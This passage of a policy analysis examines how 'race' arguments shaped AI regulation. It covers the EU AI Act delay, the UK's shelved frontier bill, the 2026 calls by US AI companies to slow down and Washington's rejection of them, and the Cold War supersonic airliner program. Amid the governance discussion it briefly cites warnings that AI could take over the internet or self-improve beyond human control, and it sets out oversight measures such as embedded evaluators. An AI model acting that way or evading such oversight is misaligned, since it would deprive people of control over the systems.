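The last row matters most for frontier AI. The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and a company can train a much stronger model without triggering any of them. The duties on general-purpose models, which require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks, stayed in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. None of these duties was meant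 to slow the growth of AI capabilities, so the delay is weak evidence that race rhetoric makes Europeans refuse a slowdown.

In Parliament, supporters of the delay argued mostly for predictability. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it confirmed that technical standards were ready, or on a backstop date if that came first. Members of Parliament wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan, and the final law has them. They also pushed for the ban on sexual images. The marking duty begins two months earlier than the Commission had proposed, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament would probably not have added bans and shortened deadlines if it had mainly wanted to free companies for a race.

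### Why Brussels changed its mind

The official explanation for the postponement is that the European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the postponement was partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines they needed before the duties began. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and pay lawyers to check.

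This explanation fits the details well, since the EU postponed the duties that depended most on standards, and the Commission initially tied the new dates to when the standards would be ready. But late standards did not force the EU to rewrite the law. The Commission could first have tried issuing its own technical specifications, which the AI Act allows when standards are missing. Danish Standards has a professional interest in treating standards as essential, though the Commission gave the same reason.

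Compliance costs were another motive for delay, though they were modest by the Commission's own estimates. Its 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking compliance, which together come to 5–9% of the system's price. Companies complained that the real costs would be higher, especially for firms setting up a quality management system for the first time. These costs fall on companies that sell AI for sensitive uses and have little to do with who builds the strongest model.

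The United States put trade pressure on the EU over its digital rules. Trump called EU fines on technology companies "a form of taxation" in January 2025, TechRepublic reports, and in August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. But American officials complained most about the EU's laws on online competition and content, which the omnibus left alone. In the spring of 2025 they also pressed the Commission to drop its code of practice for general-purpose models, which it published anyway that July. If trade pressure had driven the omnibus, the frontier rules would have been the obvious ones to weaken.

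The same objection applies to the view that race rhetoric was the main cause of the delay, because a government afraid of losing the AI race should loosen the rules on frontier models first. Late standards gave the Commission a reason to delay, and a year of speeches about falling behind on competitiveness probably made it willing to reopen a law that was only 15 months old. In September 2025, two months after the Commission had ruled out any delay, Draghi called for a halt to the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

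### The case that Europe's rules cost it the lead

Defenders of the delay say that Europe's rules had already done it serious harm. In 2024 American organizations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Meta withheld a new Llama model from the EU that summer, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

The best evidence is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Users lost some apps they would have valued, and the effect on small developers was larger than the claim that rules need not slow companies down would suggest.

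This shows that broad rules on many small firms can be expensive, but it doesn't show that the AI Act prevented Europe from producing a leading AI company. The Act's first duties began in February 2025, after the United States had built most of its lead. Companies may have anticipated the rules once the Commission proposed them in 2021, but the shallow capital markets and other problems that Anu Bradford blames were holding Europe back long before that.

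Britain is a useful comparison because it left the EU and never adopted the AI Act. It has a stronger AI sector than most of Europe, but its most important AI company, Google DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Evidently, having no AI law was not enough for Britain to produce an independent frontier company. The comparison is rough, since Britain kept a privacy law close to the GDPR and has one-fifth of the United States' population.

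The critics' strongest point is that if companies release models later in Europe, or not at all, European businesses lose some of the benefit, even if no European company would have built those models. British ministers have taken this worry further than the EU has.

### Britain's missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and repeated the commitment after winning. Ministers planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit large language models to the AI Safety Institute for testing. City AM reports that they expected to introduce it before Christmas 2024 but then delayed it until at least the summer of 2025. Three Labour sources said ministers had become reluctant to discourage investment, particularly from American technology firms. Computing's *Government delays new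 AI Bill for six months* also attributes the delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration.

The fear of falling behind predated that administration. In 2024 a House of Lords committee said the government's focus on AI safety was too narrow. It warned that Britain could fall behind competitors and become strategically dependent on foreign technology firms, according to SCL. The committee also worried that those firms would capture their regulators, which is a reason for firmer rules.

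The government's reasons for not introducing a bill kept changing:

- By mid-2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, after a backlash from artists, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*.
- In December 2025 a minister told the House of Commons that the government's approach to AI laws was meant to "balance growth and safety", in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).
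- The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's program of legislation, had no AI bill. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, noted that the government was putting AI measures into laws for particular sectors instead.
- In the fall of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports.

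Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the training is not banned. Narayan was describing a country too small to race, and neither obstacle would protect it from a dangerous model built in California.

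The copyright dispute explains some of the delay in 2025, since a bill that had to deal with both musicians and AI companies was bound to be slow. It doesn't explain why ministers gave up the narrow testing bill, which had nothing to do with copyright. Dependence on American companies explains more of the delays than any other single factor, though much of the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources.

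### The fight over access to American models

That dependence became visible in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give unreleased models to the British institute. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason for putting American review first: "Because they're American companies."

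Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House had reversed its decision by October 11, after lobbying by Narayan.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, used this vulnerability as an argument against legislation on December 6. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports that he opposed legally requiring independent testing before release because Britain could lose access to frontier models. He said much of the race was great power competition between the United States and China, and that having rules and no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. In this version of race rhetoric, Britain isn't trying to win but must avoid annoying the countries that might.

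The danger Reynolds described is real, but Britain had no AI law in September and still lost access because of a decision in Washington. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats the same dependence as a reason to legislate. It notes that the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access to models before release, and recommends legal powers to examine models and to restrict or halt their deployment. The power to halt deployment is the closest any of these British proposals comes to a pause.

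Liam Byrne, the Labour member who chairs the committee, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether that would work depends on how much companies value the British market. The EU's experience is mildly encouraging, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed its code of practice and still sell their models there. But the EU market is several times larger than Britain's, and neither company has to give the EU the early access that they voluntarily give Britain. Reynolds also overlooks Google DeepMind, which is based in London, in claiming that there is no one to regulate.

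Some of the government's actions are hard to reconcile with his argument. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In early December, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. Ministers seem to want to hold the power to test in reserve and avoid the confrontation that using it would cause.

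Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has put international agreement first. On November 30 he told a committee of senior members of Parliament that he wanted "global guardrails" built on human control, transparency, independent checks and beneficial use (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He hopes for an agreement at the November 2027 summit of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that there is no timetable for a national AI bill.

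Burnham's position is consistent with the usual objection to slowing alone. It is also convenient, because a government can put off a difficult law for a long time by waiting for 20 countries to agree. He had read the committee a letter from the institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he acknowledged that safeguards might be needed before the summit.

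### What European and British voters were asked

These delays did not follow public opinion. In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. 87% supported a law requiring AI developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60% favored a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. A national survey by two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, had no campaigning sponsor and also found support for regulation. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% of respondents chose laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier.

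In a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey for the Commission, 84% of people in the EU thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace. The postponed duties on hiring software had a similar purpose. About two-thirds of respondents also thought that AI and similar technologies were good for the economy, so the demand for rules didn't come from hostility to the technology. Europeans also have some confidence in their regulator. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 15 of them outside Europe, the typical share of adults who trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively was 53%, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

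None of these questions included a trade-off. A Briton who wants developers to prove their models safe might answer differently if the law meant getting the best models six months after Americans do. American pollsters have often given voters that kind of choice, and majorities still chose safety, but those voters were being asked about a lead their country already had. The closest European evidence is Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people in Germany and Britain slightly prefer international rules. It supports Burnham's order of priorities, but their experiment did not ask whether people would wait for an international agreement before accepting a national law.

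## The 2026 call for a slowdown and the answer from Washington

The kind of international agreement Burnham wants would need to include the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are American. In the summer and fall of 2026, employees and then several chief executives of those companies asked Washington to help arrange a slower pace. President Trump opposed the request by citing the race with China, which the companies had used for years to argue against rules.

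### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

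They asked the American government to back an international effort to build the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted companies and governments to have "the option to buy time" if needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signers also accepted much of the usual argument against slowing, writing that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They saw this pressure, which race rhetoric presents as a reason to carry on, as a reason for governments to make joint slowing possible. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival required coordination.

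John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge has some value in a trust dilemma, where each side slows only if it expects the other to. Managers at OpenAI could now see that many people at Anthropic and Google wanted the same thing they did, but they learned nothing new about Beijing, the rival that mattered most in Washington.

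### The September call

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports Amodei's most specific warning, that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating with China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

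Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed Amodei. Altman told Fortune that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027, and that its officials had discussed pausing some tests. He also suggested that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

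Most of this support required no sacrifice from the executives. Agreeing with a rival on social media doesn't slow any training runs, and the evaluators would monitor the companies without slowing them down. Still, the heads of competing companies had never before agreed so publicly that they were all going too fast.

### Trump's answer, and his allies'

Reporters asked Trump about the call the next day in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said the United States was leading China, adding, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not materialize. He also thought that winning would help with the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

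Trump made two arguments against a slowdown, one about China and one that AI can't go badly wrong, and either would have been enough for him. The second would apply even if China had no AI industry, and he relied mainly on it on September 14. He telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax". On social media he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. It is therefore unclear from his words how much China had to do with his refusal.

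House Speaker Mike Johnson relied more heavily on competition with China. He told CNN there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", presumably meaning overtake. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and he considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Johnson also said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". That made the race an argument against any quick legislation, including rules that would not slow development much.

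Johnson nonetheless accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" and wanted industry leaders to work them out in "one big meeting". Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, criticized Republican leaders for letting members go home for the last part of September.

David Sacks, who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, gave the companies an answer that is hard to reconcile with Trump's. He told them to "go ahead", saying he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they were partly worried about lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

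If a slower pace would hand the lead to China, Sacks should have urged the companies to keep going. He may have doubted that they would really slow down. He was right that a company can slow down alone without permission, but the companies did need permission for a coordinated slowdown, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can face antitrust suits. Stanciuc reports that Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

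### Beijing's answer

On September 14, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also criticized the idea, calling the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). People in China saw the call, like the limits on chip exports, as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving" and noted that it appeared just as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking.

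The reaction gives some support to the claim that China would not slow down in return. But Amodei had combined his proposal with a demand that the United States keep advanced chips from China. Beijing was being asked to limit its pace on terms that would keep it behind, and few governments would agree to that. Its reply is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer without the chip controls.

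Paul Triolo, who follows technology policy at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. Triolo thought an agreement was a long way off because the two governments had not settled basic matters, such as which models to test and how.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after Trump rejected the slowdown. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Nobody explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

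The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. But the Chinese State Council's account, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, referring to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

Most accounts of the summit were unenthusiastic. Jamieson Greer, the U.S. trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation unchanged. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) were more positive and argued that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

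Progress after that was slow. On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and exchange standards for testing models, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). The channel that the leaders had agreed on in September had apparently not yet been set up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

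None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel might help with a later slowdown by giving each government some practice in telling the other about failures. But it relies on each side's honesty, so it can't replace verification.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, four days after the Washington summit, Trump gathered the heads of the AI companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and companies policing themselves.

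The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding, and it refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

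A White House task force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The Accord is valuable as oversight. An auditor could find problems that a company's managers would rather not see, and because six competitors accepted the same obligation at the same time, none can complain that a rival is avoiding it. But a company that passed every audit could still build stronger models as fast as it liked.

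### Amodei's five principles

On November 30 Amodei proposed going beyond the Accord with legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test the models and audit the companies;
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like that of employees;
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself without people controlling the process;
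- the government must be able to pace the frontier as a whole.

The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Only the last two principles involve slowing down. The others concern oversight, which the Accord already partly covers on a voluntary basis. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thought the United States should slow down enough to be careful while seeking an agreement with China and keeping its chip controls.

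Graylin puts the American lead over China at two or three months, about as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants companies to wait. Each wait would shorten the lead by less than the full wait, because companies could go on with research that didn't use the new model. But that exception won't help much if AI does a large share of the research. After a few rounds of waiting, the lead would depend on chip controls holding China back or on China slowing down too.

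### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). He had made the same charge in September, accusing Amodei of wanting rules that would entrench the early leaders and hold back newer rivals.

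This criticism has some merit. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants to require, so the requirements would cost it less than a company starting from nothing. The waiting period would also apply to the followers once their models were strong enough, so it might preserve the order of the leading American companies. But it would first bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A proposal can also be good even if it serves its author's interests. Legislators who worry about small firms can exempt them.

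Sacks had said the rules would entrench the leading companies, but Trump made nearly the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Neither complaint concerned China, and both men used theirs as a reason for suspicion, though at most one of them can be right about the same set of rules.

### Companies that had made the race argument themselves

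Stanciuc points out that the companies behind the September call build most of the frontier models in the United States' race with China. They had also spent years telling Washington how much the race mattered. Amodei told senators in 2023 that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries, and OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House linked every proposal to China. Trump was repeating what the companies had told Washington when he said that whoever wins AI wins.

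This hurt the call in two ways. Officials who had accepted the companies' account of the stakes now heard them ask for a delay, without any sign that China had become less threatening. Critics such as Babic could also attribute the change to commercial motives, since companies with a shrinking lead have an obvious interest in a rule that stops rivals from catching up.

Amodei replies that he never favored a race of that kind. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", meaning that a successful company can make careful practices attractive to employees and customers, so that its rivals copy them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As an example of how rivals come to copy a practice, he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He writes that those companies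 then usually become much more interested in the practice.

He admits a "real tension" in this, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that the old compromise is harder to sustain now that AI is advancing so fast.

This reply mostly answers the charge of inconsistency. In a trust dilemma, it makes sense to race while everyone else is racing and still prefer that everyone slow down. The employees' statement in July described that position. The reply is less convincing against the charge that the companies taught Washington to put winning first. Amodei still says that authoritarian states must not get there first, in the same paragraph where he says the industry has to slow down. A president can accept the warning about authoritarian states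 and ignore the call to slow down.

It's hard to tell how much this mattered to the outcome. Trump already disliked Amodei, and he had dismissed fears of extinction two days before the essay appeared. A company that had always asked for caution might have gotten the same answer.

### Three bills in Congress

By then Congress had many AI bills but had passed none of the important ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. After Amodei's call, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The November elections changed the prospects for legislation because Democrats will control both chambers from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*),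 although Trump could still veto what they pass.

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much they would slow development and in how their sponsors deal with China.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main addition | Answer to the China objection |
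| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Checks by independent organizations, without binding federal safety standards | Sponsors of the July version said it would keep the United States the global leader |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | None that Hashim and colleagues report |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do, limits on the growth of capabilities | None that Hashim and colleagues report |

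The FRONTIER Act is the clearest answer. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version in July with Trahan among its cosponsors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophes and keep the country the global leader in AI, because it covers only the largest developers and most advanced models and would give companies clear rules instead of a patchwork of state ones.

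This answers the complaint about paperwork fairly well. It does little to answer someone who thinks that any delay helps China, but the bill would cause little delay. The revised version has also lost half of the argument. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June Obernolte and Trahan had a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new FRONTIER Act, though Trahan is still talking to him.

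Schiff could answer the claim that licensing would lose the AI race by pointing to his bill's design. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's licensing system would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. If the White House can already hold back a model without believing it has lost the race, it can't easily claim that a license would lose it. Companies could also keep training stronger models while they waited for approval, though they would lose sales in the meantime, and customers abroad might turn to Chinese models.

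The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three bills that directly covers the pace of development, is the most open to the objection. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could also limit what goes into developing the models, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues mention no condition that China do the same, so the center would have the legal power to impose a unilateral slowdown.

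It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, so the race argument evidently doesn't deter every Republican from supporting limits on speed. One sponsor of a discussion draft is weak evidence, though. The more common Republican position is probably that of Representative Nathaniel Moran, who argued in December for safeguards that still let America move fast.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately allow emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. If Amodei is right that AI could be capable of taking over the internet within a year, the bill's main protections would take effect too late.

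### What the race argument blocked

Washington refused a slowdown but accepted oversight if it was voluntary. Within three months of the September call, the Trump administration had endorsed outside auditors and board oversight, set a deadline for hiring the auditors, and agreed with China to share information about incidents, but it had accepted no limit on the speed of development. Trump and Johnson both cited China in September, and the race argument was most clearly effective against limits on speed.

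Its effect on mandatory rules is less clear. Johnson used it to argue against emergency legislation, and the House passed nothing that month. But the midterm elections were seven weeks away, members were about to go home, and Trump preferred light regulation for many reasons besides China. By December lawmakers were proposing stricter rules than in June, even though competition with China had not eased.

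There is also reason to doubt that fear of China was the main obstacle even to a slowdown. If it had been, the obvious remedy was to ask Xi to slow down too. Trump had two chances to ask in the following ten weeks, but the published outcomes of both meetings contain no such proposal. He may have expected Xi to refuse after Beijing's talk of fear-mongering, but if he had thought the danger was real and China was the only difficulty, he would have had good reason to try.

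The administration had already shown that it could tolerate a delay. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control laws because no AI safety law gave it the power. The models were among the strongest in the country, and holding them back used up some of the time that Trump later said the United States could not spare. In June, though, the White House had decided for itself which danger justified a delay, and it could end the delay whenever it liked.

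## The American supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

In March 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner that the race with foreign rivals had helped to sustain for eight years. Britain and France were already test-flying Concorde, and the Soviet Union was test-flying the Tu-144. Congress cancelled the program even though President Nixon wanted the United States to keep its lead, as President Trump did with AI in 2026, and members knew that cancellation could leave the market to foreign planes.

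### How Concorde started the American program

Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), had lobbied for an American supersonic transport, or SST, since 1961. He turned down several British offers to build one together, which helped push the British toward the French. According to *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982), the announcement of Concorde in November 1962 gave Halaby his best argument. He warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde could end American leadership in civil aviation, eliminate more than 50,000 jobs and leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft. He also warned that a future president might have to fly in a foreign plane.

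Halaby later recalled that Kennedy associated Concorde with the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and wanted to beat him. On June 4, 1963, Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced that it had ordered six Concordes. The next day, Kennedy committed the country to building a better plane. Time reported the following week that foreign competition had obviously determined the timing.

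The Soviet Union mattered too, at least at first. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision, the Soviet threat to American prestige was a major factor. George Kennan, the ambassador to Yugoslavia, objected that the United States should not make its competition with the Soviet Union look like "some sort of sporting contest". He thought it supremely unimportant whether Americans could fly to Paris in two hours instead of six. The State Department recommended against hurrying just to "win". Horwitch finds that no major American official ever saw the Tu-144 as a serious threat to the aviation industry. Both Horwitch and the *Editorial Note* can be right, since a Soviet plane could embarrass the United States even if no Western airline bought it.

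### What Boeing was to build, and who paid

Kennedy asked for a 350,000-pound plane that could fly at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound, use existing airports and cost no more to operate than ordinary jets. He listed three dangers that could justify changing or ending the program: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and too much public disturbance from sonic booms. A supersonic plane makes these explosive noises along its whole route, in a strip tens of miles wide. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had already concluded that the program had no economic justification.

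Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings could change position in flight. The machinery proved too heavy, and Boeing switched to fixed wings. By then the plane weighed 750,000 pounds, as much as a 747. Its sonic boom would reach about 3.5 pounds per square foot during acceleration. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds to thunder or an explosion at close range. These figures come from *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*. The two physicists admired the plane's critics but took most of their evidence from government documents and hearings.

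Kennedy wanted the manufacturers to pay 25% of the development costs. The manufacturers complained, and two financiers he had asked to review the matter recommended 10%. In the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 92d Congress, First Session* (1971), Representative Thomas Pelly said the government would have spent $864 million by the end of March 1971. Finishing the two prototypes would have brought the total to about $1.3 billion. The government hoped to recover its money through royalties on planes sold.

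### The proposal to delay both planes

In early 1965 the British aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, invited Halaby and the French minister to discuss their programs and a possible agreement to delay both planes. The American embassy in London supported a deal on timing, and described a trust dilemma in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. It predicted that the British and French would rush if they thought the Americans were catching up, but would otherwise probably take a year or two longer and run a more efficient program. The Americans could then solve their own problems "without looking over our shoulder at the competition".

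In *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Ball*, George Ball authorized Halaby to attend the meeting but told him that the United States would not commit to any schedule. The State Department's record of the February 16 meeting shows that Jenkins offered only general ideas. Halaby said the United States did not see the situation as a competitive race, although he had titled his 1962 memo to Kennedy "Race to the Supersonic Transport".

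Stephen Enke, a Pentagon economist, tried again in January 1966, when he went to Paris and London to discuss slowing both programs proportionately. He found the British resigned to losing money on Concorde. The FAA opposed the idea, and General Jewell Maxwell, who ran the American program, gave his reasons in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that February. He thought the Europeans would be foolish to give up a lead of three years or more, and he feared that Congress would cut the program's funds if it learned of an attempt to delay both planes. If the United States did negotiate, he preferred to wait until 1968, when both sides would face very large bills.

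Maxwell's fear of Congress is the most revealing reason, because it would have applied even if the Europeans had been eager to agree. He conceded that a longer schedule would remove an expensive overlap between testing and production. But the race helped the FAA get its money, so an agreement to slow down threatened the program. Britain and France might have refused anyway, since French officials insisted that they could and would build Concorde. An agreement would at least have been easy to verify, because nobody can put an airliner into service in secret.

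### The argument for staying ahead

Inside the government, the race argument did more to prevent cancellation than to speed up the work. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who chaired the president's advisory committee on the plane, doubted that Concorde was much of a threat and said it should not dictate the American schedule. The FAA kept collecting favorable reports about Concorde to answer him. In 1966 its new head asked Vice President Humphrey to support giving the program the top industrial priority rating, so that the country could keep "a reasonable international competitive position" (McKee, in *Memorandum From the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Agency*).

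When Congress took up the question, supporters made four main arguments about competition, and critics had an answer to each.

| Argument | Supporters | Critics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestige | Nixon wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport" | The plane would meet no social need, and public money had better uses |
| Jobs | Pelly, whose state was home to Boeing, said thousands of jobs in practically every state depended on it | The economist George Eads produced a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back in subcontracts |
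| Trade balance | The Department of Transportation projected a loss of $72 billion through 1990 without an American plane | Faster flights would send more American tourists and their dollars abroad |
| Falling behind | Maxwell said Concorde could enter service three or four years earlier | Paul Volcker, then a Treasury official, saw no serious threat to American leadership |

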